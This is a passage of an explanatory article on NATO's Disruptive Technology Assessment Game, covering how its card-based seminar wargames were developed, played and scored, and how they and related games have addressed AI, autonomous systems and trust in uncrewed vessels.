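# NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game and Its Use on AI

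## What is the Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, and who made it?

The Disruptive Technology Assessment Game (DTAG) is a wargame that two NATO research groups developed between 2006 and 2012. Military officers and scientists play it together to judge whether technologies still in the laboratory could change how armed forces operate.

The game addresses the difficulty of planning military purchases many years ahead. Gitanjali Adlakha-Hutcheon, a Canadian defence scientist who later adapted the game for her own country, says that buying air and sea carriers requires planning at least 10 to 15 years ahead. Buyers therefore have to guess which technologies will matter by the time the equipment arrives. That guess depends on knowing both immature technologies and military operations, but scientists seldom know what a commander would do with the technologies, and officers have little reason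 to follow laboratory work.

For years the usual remedy was the technology watch list, which names promising fields and rates how mature each one is. Webb, Goodman and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Potential Implications of Technologies on Military and Security Operations*, reviewed these lists for Canada's defence department. They found that the lists were fairly easy to compile and that different nations' lists looked very similar. The hard part, which Australian analysts called "So what?", was working out what the technologies meant for military operations. A planner who sees quantum sensors on a list still doesn't know what an enemy might do with them. Secrecy made this harder, because scientists often could not get the access to military staff that they needed to discuss such questions.

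The DTAG is a seminar wargame, in which two opposing teams play by talking. They plan the same operation twice, first with current equipment and then with cards describing imagined future systems, and analysts compare the plans. One side explains its plan, the other responds, and they argue it out in front of a moderator, without a detailed rulebook or a computer model to calculate losses. By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the adversary. Heesmans (2010), in *How to use 'soft' OA methods to explore future IED threat*, a set of slides from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the game's purpose as building a bridge between the military and researchers, each bringing its own expertise.

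### What "disruptive" means here

The people involved in the game meant something more specific by "disruptive technology" than the everyday sense of a powerful new technology, though their definitions differed slightly.

Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, took the most sceptical view. Webb and colleagues report that Dstl told the NATO group that "disruptive technology" was almost a contradiction in terms, because a technology disrupts only a force that has not prepared for it and is otherwise ordinary evolution. Dstl attributed disruption to faster introduction, combinations of technologies, weaker moral, legal or ethical constraints, and the way people use the technology. None of these is a property of a single device, so they cannot be found by examining the device alone. Dstl concluded that a method that reduces surprise also reduces disruption, although Britain still wanted a technological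 edge of its own.

The Canadian scientists who adapted the game reached a similar view. In *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1 Report and Analysis*, Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues (2012) explain that a technology's disruptive potential is hard to determine because the disruption comes from using it in a new way. For example, in their October 2010 session, scientists proposed non-lethal weapons to knock out a group of kidnappers so that troops could recover the hostage. The officers playing Red responded with a device that would kill the hostage if it detected the weapon's electromagnetic pulse. They also planned to contaminate Blue's fuel, which required no new technology.

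In the game, a technology counts as disruptive if having it makes a force change its plan fundamentally. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues describe the test as the difference between a team's plan with a card and its plan without it. Analysts can observe this difference, so they do not need to ask an expert how revolutionary a laser is, for example. A card that only makes the old plan go more smoothly scores low, however impressive the engineering.

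This test and Dstl's definition can give different results. If a force had prepared for years for a new weapon but still had to rewrite its plan when the weapon appeared, the weapon would count as disruptive in the game, although Dstl would call it evolutionary.

### The first NATO group

NATO's research body was then the Research and Technology Organisation (RTO); its successor is the Science and Technology Organization (STO). It works through panels of national experts. The relevant panel, System Analysis and Studies (SAS), handles operational analysis, the study of how forces and equipment perform in military tasks, and sets up numbered groups for particular studies. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO body that develops the alliance's future concepts and capabilities, showed interest in the disruptive technology work from early on.

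According to Webb and colleagues, that work began with an exploratory team, which settled its terms of reference in January 2006. NATO approved a full task group in March for three years. Their paper does not give the group's number, but the dates and the card-based method fit SAS-062. The *Final Report Summary* on a later civil project, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, names SAS-062 as the group that developed the DTAG.

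The group set out to assess expected technologies and how they would affect military systems and operations, whether NATO forces or their opponents used them. It also wanted to avoid wasted effort, since member states were each making their own technology forecasts and usually kept the results to themselves. Several allies also thought a wargame on the subject would need more resources than one or two nations could supply. Webb and colleagues connect much of the wider allied interest in technological surprise to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they class as a low-technology surprise. The hijackers had done so much damage without advanced weapons that the allies worried about what attackers with better technology might do.

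The group planned a pilot game for November 2006 in Toronto. It intended to merge the nations' watch lists into 50 to 80 cards for individual technologies, then condense those into 10 to 15 "Idea of Systems" (IoS) cards, each describing a future system that players could use. The change from technologies to systems matters because a commander can do very little with an advance in materials science but can plan with a surveillance system. The group borrowed its setting from the NATO School in Oberammergau, choosing a fictional conflict called the Zoran Sea Crisis because so many participants would already know it. It planned to use urban warfare, a terrorist attack and natural disasters as later settings.

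The 2006 plan for the pilot had a technology group with its own subgroup, an intelligence and policy group, a military group, a separate floor for Red and Blue, analysts, and a referee. By 2010, the version in *How to use 'soft' OA methods to explore future IED threat* was much simpler, with Red, Blue, a small "white team" of senior officers and lead scientists, and one or more moderators. Scientists sat inside the opposing teams, whereas the 2006 plan had them passing cards to the players from outside.

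The study was titled "Assessment of Possible Disruptive Technologies for Defence and Security". Its final results were presented at a meeting of the SAS panel in Edinburgh on 21 and 22 October 2008, according to *NATO RTO SAS Panel Meeting*, a short notice from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. The results seem to have been published later, because the Canadian scientists cite a SAS-062 report on the game from February 2010.

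### The second group and the Madrid game

A second group, SAS-082, refined the method and reported in 2012 under the title "Disruptive Technologies Assessment Game: Evolution and Validation". The group probably began with a meeting at RTO headquarters in Paris on 16 and 17 March of an unstated year. An HCSS notice, *Disruptive Technology Assessment Games*, describes the meeting as the kick-off for a three-year project built around playing DTAGs, but does not give the group's number.

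Michel Rademaker, an analyst and later a director at HCSS, connects most of these events. He attended the Edinburgh meeting and led the Paris one. Adlakha-Hutcheon cites works from 2008 and 2012 with Rademaker as first author as references for NATO's use of the DTAG.

He also led the game in Madrid from 23 to 26 May 2011, as announced in HCSS's *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* (2011). Technicians, operational analysts and military officers were to come from eight countries, some in NATO and others in the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme for non-members. Over the four days, they would play four scenarios and assess the potential of ideas for future military systems and the threat they posed. According to the notice, if a system looked important in play, the technologies essential to it could merit further analysis. The game served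 here to identify topics for further research rather than to forecast.

The Madrid notice is an announcement, so it contains no results. The other HCSS notices and the Canadian and Dutch accounts of the method also don't list the technologies that either NATO group judged most disruptive. HCSS was not a neutral observer either, since one of its staff led the Madrid game. These documents are good evidence that the games took place and of who took part, but they aren't evidence that the games picked the right technologies.

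### Beyond the NATO groups

Other organisations took up the game before SAS-082 had finished. In the Netherlands, TNO built it into a study of improvised explosive devices and possible countermeasures. In Canada, officers and scientists played an adapted version at a defence laboratory in Suffield on 3 and 10 March 2010 (Bogner, 2010, *Disruptive Technology Assessment Game*). That version grew into the Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD). ACT derived a Concept Development Assessment Game (CDAG) from the original game. *Concept Development Assessment Games* describes CDAG as a very similar method with a different focus and goal.

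The best documented civilian use came from ETCETERA, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2011 to November 2013. It set out in part to find emerging technologies that could matter for civil security between 2020 and 2030. Three research institutes searched in parallel, each with its own method, and together listed 127 technologies. Only five turned up in more than one search, which surprised the project team and suggests that a watch list depends heavily on who compiles it.

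The ETCETERA project converted the DTAG into a Security Emerging Technology Assessment Game (SETAG). The project focused on what future technologies would make possible, so it dropped the question of disruption. Two teams of the equipment's prospective end users moved around a board whose fields represented operational situations. At each field they identified the challenge, explained how their cards could help and discussed alternatives with the other team. CORDIS describes no adversary and no first round without the cards. A game without those features cannot show whether a technology upsets anyone's plan, so SETAG results are not disruption findings in NATO's sense.

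The project held two SETAGs, one in the Netherlands with Dutch players and one in Spain with Spanish players. According to the project's executive summary, the games supported the ranking of the 127 technologies, but their role in the detailed account is smaller. Experts had already rated the technologies for security relevance, timing and ethical concerns, and the games served as a check on that desk research. The players voted on 14 cards, made by recombining only 16 of the 127 technologies.

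The checks the games did provide gave mixed results. When players voted on the cards, three came out ahead of the rest. Analysts found no similar pattern in the cards teams used during play, and the Dutch and Spanish sessions differed widely in how many cards they used per scenario. CORDIS says actual use would normally be the more direct test of what people want, but concludes that "no definitive conclusions" follow from it here. The two sessions also had different numbers and types of participants and different task forms, and with only two games there was no way to tell which of these differences mattered.

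Analysts then traced the popular cards back to the technologies behind them. The ones that attracted most attention were:

- cognitive radio, which adapts to the frequencies available around it
- homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while the data stay encrypted
- smart textiles
- terahertz imaging
- integrated sensors for traces of explosives

This step is open to some doubt because the players had been looking at finished systems. One of the cards credited to homomorphic encryption was a cloud service for cracking passwords, which police officers can want without having any view on the encryption method. If the value of a technology lies in its use, as Dstl and the Canadians argued, a vote for one use is weak evidence about the technology in general.

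The games also had little visible effect on the project's later ranking of six technologies, which drew on separate scenario workshops and an expert survey. Homomorphic encryption ranked first, but cognitive radio ranked fourth and terahertz sensors last. CORDIS acknowledges that the later work made too little use of some valuable observations from the games, and that preparing the cards took great effort. It still recommends the SETAG as a basis for future gaming in European security research. It is much less confident about the technology results from the project as a whole, and calls the idea of deriving a research agenda from them "too far-fetched".

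## How is a game prepared, played and analysed?

The original DTAG has an opponent and a first round without cards, both of which the ETCETERA project left out. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2021) explains the procedure in little more than a page of its concept development handbook, a guide for staff who draft and test new ideas about how NATO should operate. Most of the detail about team sizes and timings comes from Dutch and Canadian scientists who ran their own versions.

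### Preparing the cards and scenarios

The organisers first choose technologies and turn them into IoS cards. A card can combine several future technologies or add a new technology to equipment that forces already have. The system it describes should be able to change how a force or its adversary would deal with the situation. It should also be feasible within the period the game covers, because the organisers would learn nothing from a card for an invisible army, even though it would change every plan.

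According to *How to use 'soft' OA methods to explore future IED threat*, each of TNO's cards described a system and could also cover its assumptions, critical performance, underlying technologies, affordability, acceptability and training requirements, with references to studies. Officers could therefore reject a system for practical reasons, such as the time needed to train troops, even if they believed it would work.

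TNO started with separate workshops for researchers and soldiers so that each group could think in its own way. TNO's researchers used morphological analysis to come up with the systems. They listed the parts of a device that could vary and the options for each part, as one might list the possible wheels, tyres and colours of a car. They then put the list away and sketched their own ideas, and also tried different combinations from the list. The results became scenarios for a further workshop on countermeasures.

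The scenario needs as much care as the cards. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises organisers to avoid both too much and too little detail, and to put the teams in specific situations that stimulate creativity and prevent boredom. Teams given too little detail have to invent the situation before they can plan, and too much detail may leave them only one sensible plan. Canadian organisers usually set their games 10 to 15 years in the future, but for cyber operations they treat even three years as the far future.

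The handbook recommends playing the game at the start of work on a new concept, when staff most need fresh approaches. It also treats the preparation as useful in itself, because people have to think about unfamiliar uses of technology to write the cards.

### Planning the same operation twice

In the first phase, the moderators explain the scenario and both teams plan with current equipment and procedures. Officers lead because this kind of planning is their profession. Each team produces a course of action (CoA), its plan for reaching its objectives, and the teams then set their plans against each other in a "military-led" confrontation. By the end, the analysts have a baseline plan from each side, and each team roughly knows what the other intends.

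TNO gave each of two teams two to five officers, one or two scientists and an analyst. The white team had one or two senior officers, one or two lead scientists and a lead analyst. Together, the three teams had 11 to 21 people, not counting the moderators.

In the second phase, the teams receive the same military order and a bundle of IoS cards. They may use only a limited number, which makes their choice informative because they have to pick the cards that would most change their approach. They can also invent new systems on the spot and abandon their first plan entirely.

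A second, "technology-led" confrontation follows. Bogner recounts that at the Canadian game in Suffield, the organisers marked the change by having a lieutenant-colonel chair the military confrontation and a defence scientist chair the technology one.

Analysts follow the discussions inside the teams as well as the confrontations, because they need to know why a plan changed and the confrontation reveals only the cards that a team kept. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers the rejected cards equally important. A team might drop a card because it decided that the system would never work, or because ordinary artillery would do the same job. Engineers can check the first objection, whereas the second suggests that nobody needs the system even if it works.

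In TNO's version, the teams play both rounds for every vignette, and the overall technology assessment comes only after the last one. The same card may transform one operation and be useless in another.

### Canada's two-part version

In a standard DTAG, the players receive cards that others have prepared. Canada's MAD adds a separate game, Part I, in which players invent the cards. Part II is close to the DTAG. Adlakha-Hutcheon gives the fullest account of the current design in *MAD Beyond Defence* (2022). She calls the cards "conceptual system cards" and the plans "plans of action", but they serve the same purposes as IoS cards and CoAs.

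Part I has three teams of six to eight people. Two consist of scientists, engineers or intelligence staff working for Blue, and the third is a Red team of officers. All three hear the same vignette and write cards for it while trying to think three moves ahead of the opponent. Each card is a single slide with a catchy name and can describe a machine, a policy or a means of social influence.

The scientists' teams then face Red one at a time, trading moves and countermoves while referees decide which ones to allow. A vignette takes about three hours, or two once the players know the routine, and a session of one or two days fits three or four vignettes. Afterwards, specialists check whether the cards are technically plausible.

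Part II lasts two or three days and has two teams of six to eight, mostly officers of about the rank of major from the army, navy and air force. They draft baseline plans, then receive selected cards and revise the plans knowing what the opponent intends. This again takes about three hours per vignette. Some referees have operational expertise and others have technical expertise. Only four cards reached Part II at Suffield, where eight officers and two scientific advisers played them.

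The Blue side must respect the laws of armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions, and organisers can also require it to follow Canadian military doctrine when it uses current or near-term equipment. Red has much more freedom, so the game can show an unlawful weapon's disruptive potential only when Red uses it.

### The Ottawa game of October 2010

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the defence department's research agency, ran Part I in Ottawa on 5 and 6 October 2010. The 24 participants came from seven DRDC centres and four military organisations. The acknowledgements in the report by Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues list 20 players, seven of them officers, and four referees.

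The organisers set the game in the Horn of Africa between 2020 and 2030, with Canadian troops supporting Somaliland and African Union forces. They asked for systems in seven technology areas, taken from a list of 11 that the department considered potentially disruptive:

- quantum capabilities
- microsatellites
- virtual reality and neural interfaces
- non-conventional weapons
- novel power sources
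- biology-based solutions, such as biometrics and broad-spectrum therapies
- internet-based social networking

The five vignettes covered a hostage rescue, unrest in refugee camps, cyberattacks on military command systems, piracy, and the protection of a road-building project. For the refugee camps, one team of scientists designed flexible piping that would deliver clean water, nutrients and medicine. For the cyberattacks, they proposed a network with an AI "immune system" that would disable attackers' computers. For piracy, they wanted to supply the region with fuel that would turn to gel on a remote signal. Red pointed out that if it discovered the signal, it could use it to stop its victims' ships.

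The participants produced 47 cards in total. The two teams of scientists, called Purple teams, wrote 18, Red wrote 13, and individuals wrote 16 after the last vignette. Red never faced these 16, so about a third of the cards were not tested.

The 18 Purple cards probably contain fewer than 18 separate ideas, because the two teams thought very much alike. The organisers suspected that their own arrangements had partly caused this, since each research centre had sent two people, one for each team, and everyone had read the same background material on the seven technology areas.

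In the solo session, seven of the 16 cards involved new power sources, which none of the team cards had taken as their main technology. Players had recognised during the vignettes that many of their systems would need better power supplies, but a team given a task such as rescuing a hostage will naturally design a system for that task first.

Red often bypassed the scientists' cards instead of attacking them. In the road-building vignette, the Purple teams had prepared for attacks on the road, but Red attacked the banks that would pay the contractors. The organisers thought this was realistic but that it did little to improve the cards. They proposed that Red concentrate on each card's weaknesses and that both sides then meet to fix them. Adlakha-Hutcheon's 2022 description of Part I includes no such meeting.

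### The hostage vignette

The hostage rescue shows how an exchange worked. An armed group of more than 100 had captured a regional VIP and was driving in a convoy towards the border with Puntland, a neighbouring region in dispute with Somaliland. African Union troops nearby were too few to stop the convoy. Blue had to recover the hostage, block the convoy, watch the disputed border and keep command of the operation. Red wanted to provoke conflict along the border, turn local groups against the foreign troops and disrupt the local security forces.

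The first Purple team wrote three cards. "Quantum Tech Microsatellites" would monitor the region at a resolution of less than a metre. The "deployable location-based network" was an array of ground sensors that would detect a biochip implanted in the VIP before the kidnapping. "Non-lethal mass sedation technology" would knock out the captors and the hostage so that troops could move in.

The second team put nearly all of this on one card, "Swarming Micro ARray Technology". Its swarm of sensors would find a radio tag on the hostage and then deliver a non-lethal attack itself.

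Red called its hostage-killing device the "sleeping man switch". The non-lethal weapon's main advantage was that Blue could use it with the hostage in the middle of the convoy, but the device made the hostage's presence the reason not to use it. Red planned to attack the water supply as well as the fuel.

The argument then went back and forth over each part of the rescue:

| Blue's move | Red's countermove | Blue's reply |
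|---|---|---|
| Watch the region from satellites | Get a friendly, technologically advanced state to deny Blue their use | Question whether Red could count on that help |
| Track the hostage's chip or tag | Shield the signal | No recorded answer |
| Place sensors on the ground | Destroy them, or persuade local people to do so | Disguise them |
| Place sensors on the ground | Jam them | Fall back on conventional methods, such as optical detection |
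| Use airborne sensors | Disable them with an electromagnetic pulse | Harden them, though Red doubted they would stay cheap and light enough to fly |
| Incapacitate the convoy | Object that sedating people in moving vehicles could harm the hostage | Choose the moment carefully and accept some risk |
| Incapacitate the convoy | Spread the vehicles out | No recorded answer |
| Incapacitate the convoy | Use the sleeping man switch | No recorded answer |

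Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues don't explain why a sedation weapon would emit the electromagnetic pulse that triggers the sleeping man switch, and a purely chemical agent presumably wouldn't trigger it. Part I is meant to expose such problems while the card is still easy to change.

### Scoring a card

DRDC planned to play the Ottawa cards in Part II in January 2011. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues wrote their report before then, so it contains no scores for the hostage cards. The scoring rule is the comparison of plans introduced earlier, which Adlakha-Hutcheon writes as a formula:

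*Potential for causing disruption = plan of action with the card − baseline plan of action*

The minus sign in what she calls basic arithmetic stands for a structured comparison of plans, for which she gives no units or scale. Analysts ask what the team now does differently and whether the card is the reason, first during play and then more formally afterwards. The card may not explain the whole difference, because by the second round the team has also had practice and has seen the opponent's first plan.

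Suppose Blue's baseline plan is to block the road before the border, surround the convoy and negotiate, because an assault could kill the hostage. With the sedation card, Blue drops the negotiation, puts everyone in the convoy to sleep and rescues the hostage. That is a fundamentally different plan, so the card scores high. If the satellite card only helps Blue choose a better place for the same roadblock, it scores low. Red's contaminated fuel gets no score, because Red could have included it in the baseline plan.

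Now suppose Red has the sleeping man switch. Blue doesn't find out until the confrontation, so its new plan still differs from the old one. The sedation card still scores high, even though the new plan would get the hostage killed, because the comparison measures how much a card changes a plan and not whether it improves the plan.

### Tracing moves and countermoves

Analysts use a second tool, the move-countermove tree, to find out whether a new plan would work against an opponent. Teams and analysts receive blank templates and fill them in during Part II. A card is a move, each response to it is a branch, and the branches continue until one side has no reply, which marks a gap in that side's capabilities.

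In Adlakha-Hutcheon's example, Blue could counter a card called "Brain Seizure", which overloads surveillance systems with input. She takes this as a sign of an existing capability. Blue could not counter another card, "Burn Storm", which she treats as a vulnerability that might justify investment in research. If the hostage exchange had taken place in Part II, the sleeping man switch would also have ended its branch with no counter from Blue. Blue might then have looked for a way to block the trigger.

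A move can also go unanswered for reasons other than missing technology. Adlakha-Hutcheon notes that play can stop because the pack has no suitable card or because the other side has made an unexpected manoeuvre. Players may also fail to use technology they have. Analysts need to know which happened before they recommend a research programme, because better training would fix some of the gaps and a larger pack would remove others.

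### After the game

In the last step of the Canadian analysis, specialists and officers sort the cards by readiness. Together they decide whether each system is still a concept, is ready for development or needs experiments, which gives planners a rough idea of when it could be available. The organisers keep the cards for later games with different vignettes.

The output is usually a shortlist. The shortlist from one Canadian game on non-kinetic methods, which don't rely on physical force, had two groups of potentially disruptive concepts. One group involved exploiting or suppressing constant electronic surveillance, and the other shaping behaviour through social media.

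The Nordic countries took a similar approach in their own series, the NordTech games, which also used IoS cards. In *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries*, a team from the Nordic defence cooperation selected the 11 cards with the highest overall impact across the series and assessed what each system could mean for the countries' defence planning, including its effects on military operations and organisations.

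## How has the game been used on AI and autonomy?

ACT ran a DTAG on autonomous systems in Norfolk, Virginia, in January 2016. It is the only documented DTAG that ACT devoted to this subject, but no public report gives its players, cards or findings, so it shows little beyond the command's interest. More detail is available on games that borrowed from the DTAG, mainly the Canadian game of 2010 and a maritime game described in 2022. NATO has also held wargames in which AI helped the players, but these were not DTAGs.

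### The Norfolk game

ACT had adopted the method by 2014, when it issued a DTAG handbook by S. Collins (cited in de Rosa and Strode, *Games to support disruptive technology adoption*, 2022). The Norfolk game was part of the Counter Unmanned Autonomous Systems project, whose staff were writing a concept, NATO's term for an agreed document proposing how to fill a gap in what forces can do. The concept covered defence against drones, robots and similar systems on land, at sea, in the air and in computer networks over about the next 20 years. Lieutenant Colonel Luca Bertonati of the Italian air force wrote about the subject in *Cutting the Bow Wave* (2016), the yearbook of CJOS COE, a NATO-accredited naval centre in Norfolk.

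The project used the DTAG slightly differently from usual. Analysts were to study both how new autonomous systems changed the conduct of operations and which countermeasures to the IoS cards mattered. If a card transformed Red's plan, they also needed to find out what could stop it.

A later workshop took the Norfolk results into account when it sorted autonomous systems into levels, from 0 for full human control to 6 for total independence. The levels measured how much a system interacts with people, regardless of how advanced its technology is. Participants then matched the levels to types of operation and military unit, and looked for weaknesses in what the systems do. A system's level affects which countermeasures are useful. Jamming the control link should stop a drone that needs constant instructions, but not a fully independent one, which has no such link.

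The game therefore contributed to the project's later work, but without seeing the cards and the teams' two plans, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the project's ideas or only supplied examples.

### A game for testing documents

ACT planned a Concept Development Assessment Game (CDAG) as a second game for the same project. ACT and TNO had developed the CDAG from the DTAG in 2009 to test draft concept documents, which need not involve technology.

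The organisers break the document into parts and put each part on a concept card. A draft on countering drones, for example, might produce one card about who may order a drone shot down and another about how units share warnings. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, a typical game has three teams of six to eight people and six half-day rounds over three days. Each round starts with a briefing, then the teams work separately on a scenario before challenging one another in a joint session. Each team plays a role, such as the planning staff of a joint force command. Analysts record the arguments and may hand out questionnaires. Lawyers or other specialists can advise the players.

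The rounds are independent, so organisers can change the roles, scenario or rules between them. In a DTAG, these must stay the same because the second plan is informative only when compared with the first.

The DTAG belongs at the start of concept work, and ACT warns that it takes a lot of resources. The CDAG can generate ideas too, but ACT thinks it works best later, as a low-risk test of a document before a live exercise. Its players wrote the document or will have to use it, so they are well placed to spot gaps, though the writers may be reluctant to conclude that the whole idea is wrong.

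For the counter-autonomy project, ACT intended to combine features of both games. Players would test the draft concept with technology cards, which stood for future systems or for situations in which forces used countermeasures. NATO's maritime interdiction training centre (NMIOTC) lists such a game on its website as the *Counter Unmanned Autonomous Systems Concept Development Assessment Game Limited Objective Experiment*. A limited objective experiment is a small one that addresses a few specific questions. The listing gives no date, question or result, so it is only an inference that players completed the game.

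NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence proposed automating part of the CDAG by replacing some cards with simulation routines and running each team's plan on a computer before the confrontation. This would have made play faster and the records more consistent, but it would have limited players to systems that someone had already modelled, whereas a team can write a new card in minutes. ACT's 2021 handbook promotes simulation for concept work in general, but still describes the CDAG as a tabletop game with cards.

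### AI in the Canadian cards of 2010

The Ottawa game of October 2010 is much better documented, although AI was not among the seven technology areas its organisers chose. They filed the card that relied most openly on AI, the network with an "immune system", under quantum capabilities and "other new technologies". The cards show what defence scientists expected of AI between 2020 and 2030 and how officers would have resisted it. They do not show whether any card would have changed a plan, because Ottawa was only Part I.

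The immune system card was called "Domestic Electronic Adversary Threat" (DEATH). It was a response to the cyberattack vignette, in which the attackers were sympathisers of the insurgents, some of them living in Canada. The network would fight computer viruses as a body fights germs, and would disable attackers' computers, for example by switching off their cooling fans. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues report that the card also relied on quantum encryption and quantum computing.

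Red accepted that Blue could protect its command networks but doubted that the wider internet would be as safe. It also pointed out that an electromagnetic pulse could disable the equipment. Its more damaging objection was that it would make its attack appear to come from someone else's machine, so the immune system would counterattack the wrong computer, possibly one of Blue's own. The scientists conceded that this could harm people whose computers Red had hijacked.

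The defensive half of the card has since become a normal research topic. A 2024 booklet of award papers from the European Defence Agency includes one on autonomous cyber-defence agents that use large language models and deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Red's objection to the counterattack half still holds, because better AI does not by itself reveal who is behind a hijacked computer. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. The DEATH card fits that description because disguising the source of an attack is an old trick that an automatic counterattack makes more rewarding.

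Both teams of scientists proposed social network analysis for the refugee camps, where there were rumours that the government was to blame for an outbreak of illness. One team's system would monitor for extremist activity, while the other team's would collect communications inside and outside the camp in real time, analyse their content and flag anything unusual. A companion card described a system that would track the crowd's movements from the air or from space, compare them with normal behaviour and pick out provocateurs.

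Red replied that Blue would first need to know what normal looked like, which is difficult in a camp full of displaced people. Red could also keep causing disturbances so that Blue never got a clean baseline. Language models in 2026 can sort and summarise huge numbers of messages, which would have been a hard part of the card's system to build in 2010. Red's objection still holds, because the models can't supply a baseline if the camp has never been calm, and an opponent who knows about the monitoring can still distort the data.

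Swarms appeared in several vignettes. Besides the sensor swarm for the hostage rescue, scientists proposed "Jolly Roger's Angry Parrots", tiny drones to protect ships from pirates. The drones would identify the crew by radio tags or biometrics and use lethal or non-lethal force against anyone else who came aboard. The other team suggested "swarmboats" that would stop suspicious vessels before they came close.

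In the hostage vignette, Red had attacked the sensors with jamming and electromagnetic pulses. Against the anti-piracy cards, it relied on disguise. Pirates would behave like ordinary fishermen and bribe real fishermen to change their habits, making the two groups harder to tell apart. Some participants also questioned whether the scientists' weapons would be legal in international waters. The parrots didn't have to recognise pirates because they treated every untagged person as an intruder, so a sailor rescued from another ship could become a target.

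Designers now assume that a swarm will have to survive jamming. The European Defence Agency's booklet includes a paper on coordinating a surveillance swarm when communications are cut off. According to Kunertova, victory in AI-driven warfare requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio and radar frequencies that forces use. Neither source shows that NATO has a swarm like the ones on the cards, but both suggest that the officers playing Red had identified a lasting problem.

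Red's own proposal to disrupt shipping with drones carrying electromagnetic, chemical, biological or radiological weapons has proved at least as relevant as the scientists' cards. NATO forces are now working on defending small vessels against drones. Unmanned Airspace's *Maritime multi-sensor counter-drone prototype tested in NATO exercise* describes how a team from the US Naval Postgraduate School installed a counter-drone system on a combat boat during the Bold Machina exercise in the Netherlands. The system combined sensors from several companies on one display. A team member said that this capability had not existed before, so even connecting a few sensors took some effort, whereas the 2010 cards had assumed swarms of sensors that worked together smoothly.

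The untested cards from the solo session included two AI-like systems. One would monitor all the world's electronic media and interrupt hostile messages with Blue's own. The other would time a soldier's shot after the soldier pulled the trigger, to make every soldier as accurate as a sniper. The second idea gives a machine part of the decision to fire and would have been a good subject for a confrontation.

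### The maritime trust game

The Canadian players mostly assumed that troops would use whatever the scientists built. De Rosa and Strode, who worked at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation, examined that assumption with the Maritime Unmanned Systems Trust (MUST) Game, which they used to study what influences a decision to send uncrewed vessels and vehicles on a mission. The wrong level of trust leads people either to leave useful equipment idle or to rely on it when they shouldn't.

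The game borrows the DTAG's idea of giving players cards about new technology, but has no opposing team or confrontation. In its fictional scenario, Red Land threatens the naval bases and undersea cables of a group of allied countries. An allied warship has collided with a Red Land fishing vessel and sunk it, killing several people. The player, a military decision-maker, must choose whether to set up a surveillance barrier across gaps of 215 to 410 nautical miles between islands. The barrier can consist of crewed ships, unmanned systems or both.

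Before play, participants sort 21 cards by their importance for trust. The cards cover the operator (such as workload and experience), the machine (such as reliability and false alarms) and the task (such as its complexity). Players then receive nine "knowledge cards" one at a time, each with a new and always accurate piece of information, such as an intelligence report or a weather forecast. After each card, they record:

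- how serious they think the threat is
- whether they would deploy the barrier
- which crewed and unmanned systems they would use
- whether they were trying to limit cost, numbers or variety
- which trust factors or other considerations affected the decision

The information first describes a growing threat and later includes an order to de-escalate. This almost reverses the DTAG's comparison, because the technology stays the same while the situation changes. The MUST Game can show when an officer becomes willing to use a machine, but not whether the machine changes the officer's plan.

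Thirty people took part over eight months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Seven played the manual version, mostly alone. Five members of NATO's standing maritime forces and 18 people appointed by national and NATO delegations played online. The five from the maritime forces insisted on answering as a team, so their session counted as one participant. They valued the discussion as training, but the analysts lost most of the individual judgements they had wanted from them.

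Players changed their decisions as the threat changed, and de Rosa and Strode chart this for two players. They say the results help show how important the trust factors are, but they don't publish their ranking of the factors. They also didn't design the game to measure how much anyone trusts the systems, so it doesn't show whether officers would trust an unmanned vessel. The paper is more useful as a description of a method than as evidence about trust.

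The published figures mainly concern what players thought of the game. Of those who returned the questionnaire, 90% found the topics very or extremely relevant to operations, and 52% found the game very or extremely realistic. All of them considered software that helps plan the use of unmanned systems very or extremely useful. However, one stated purpose of the game was to discuss how useful such software might be, which weakens this agreement as evidence. All but one of the players also showed what de Rosa and Strode call a high affinity for technology, so the results may not apply to officers who dislike new equipment.

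Researchers from the same centre also contributed to work on autonomous systems that protect harbours. *Modelling and Simulation and Wargaming to support concept development of Autonomous Systems* (Gazzaneo, Solarna and colleagues, 2020) combined wargaming with computer simulation to help develop concepts for these systems.

### AI as a tool in wargames

AI can also help run a wargame about something else. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Sentinel Vanguard 2044* (2024) describes one such game, about the forces NATO might need in 20 years' time. More than 70 participants explored how different kinds of force would cope with an adversary almost as strong as NATO. People led the play, while AI tools simulated both sides' actions and evaluated the results of the players' choices. ACT says this makes simulations more accurate, but its account includes no test of the tools or comparison with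 a game played without them.

The Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Stavanger, Norway, tested the AI itself. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment held on 28 November 2025 to find out what large language models could do in a wargame with formal rules. In the first phase, the AI played a whole game without people. It produced a coherent story but made critical mistakes in procedure. In the second phase, it worked with human players, and was good at explaining the rules but less good at carrying them out. After the organisers rewrote the rules in a more structured format, the AI followed them much better.

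The centre published no scores and did not name the models, and models have improved considerably in the year since. Still, the improvement in the third phase suggests that some of the early mistakes came from how the organisers had presented the rules. Rewriting the rules would be of limited use in a DTAG, which has few of them. Its results depend on whether a new system would make an experienced officer abandon a plan. A language model could give a convincing account but get this wrong, without breaking a rule that would expose the mistake.

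## How good is the game as foresight?

A DTAG relies on the judgement of the officers who play it, and there is little public evidence of how accurate that judgement is. SAS-082's 2012 report, held in the STO's archive, has "validation" in its title, but ACT, HCSS and the Canadian scientists don't explain in their accounts of the game what the group validated or how.

### What validation could mean

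The group may have meant that the procedure works, in that teams from different countries can play the game and give analysts plans worth comparing. The known activities fit this, since HCSS describes a project built around playing the games.

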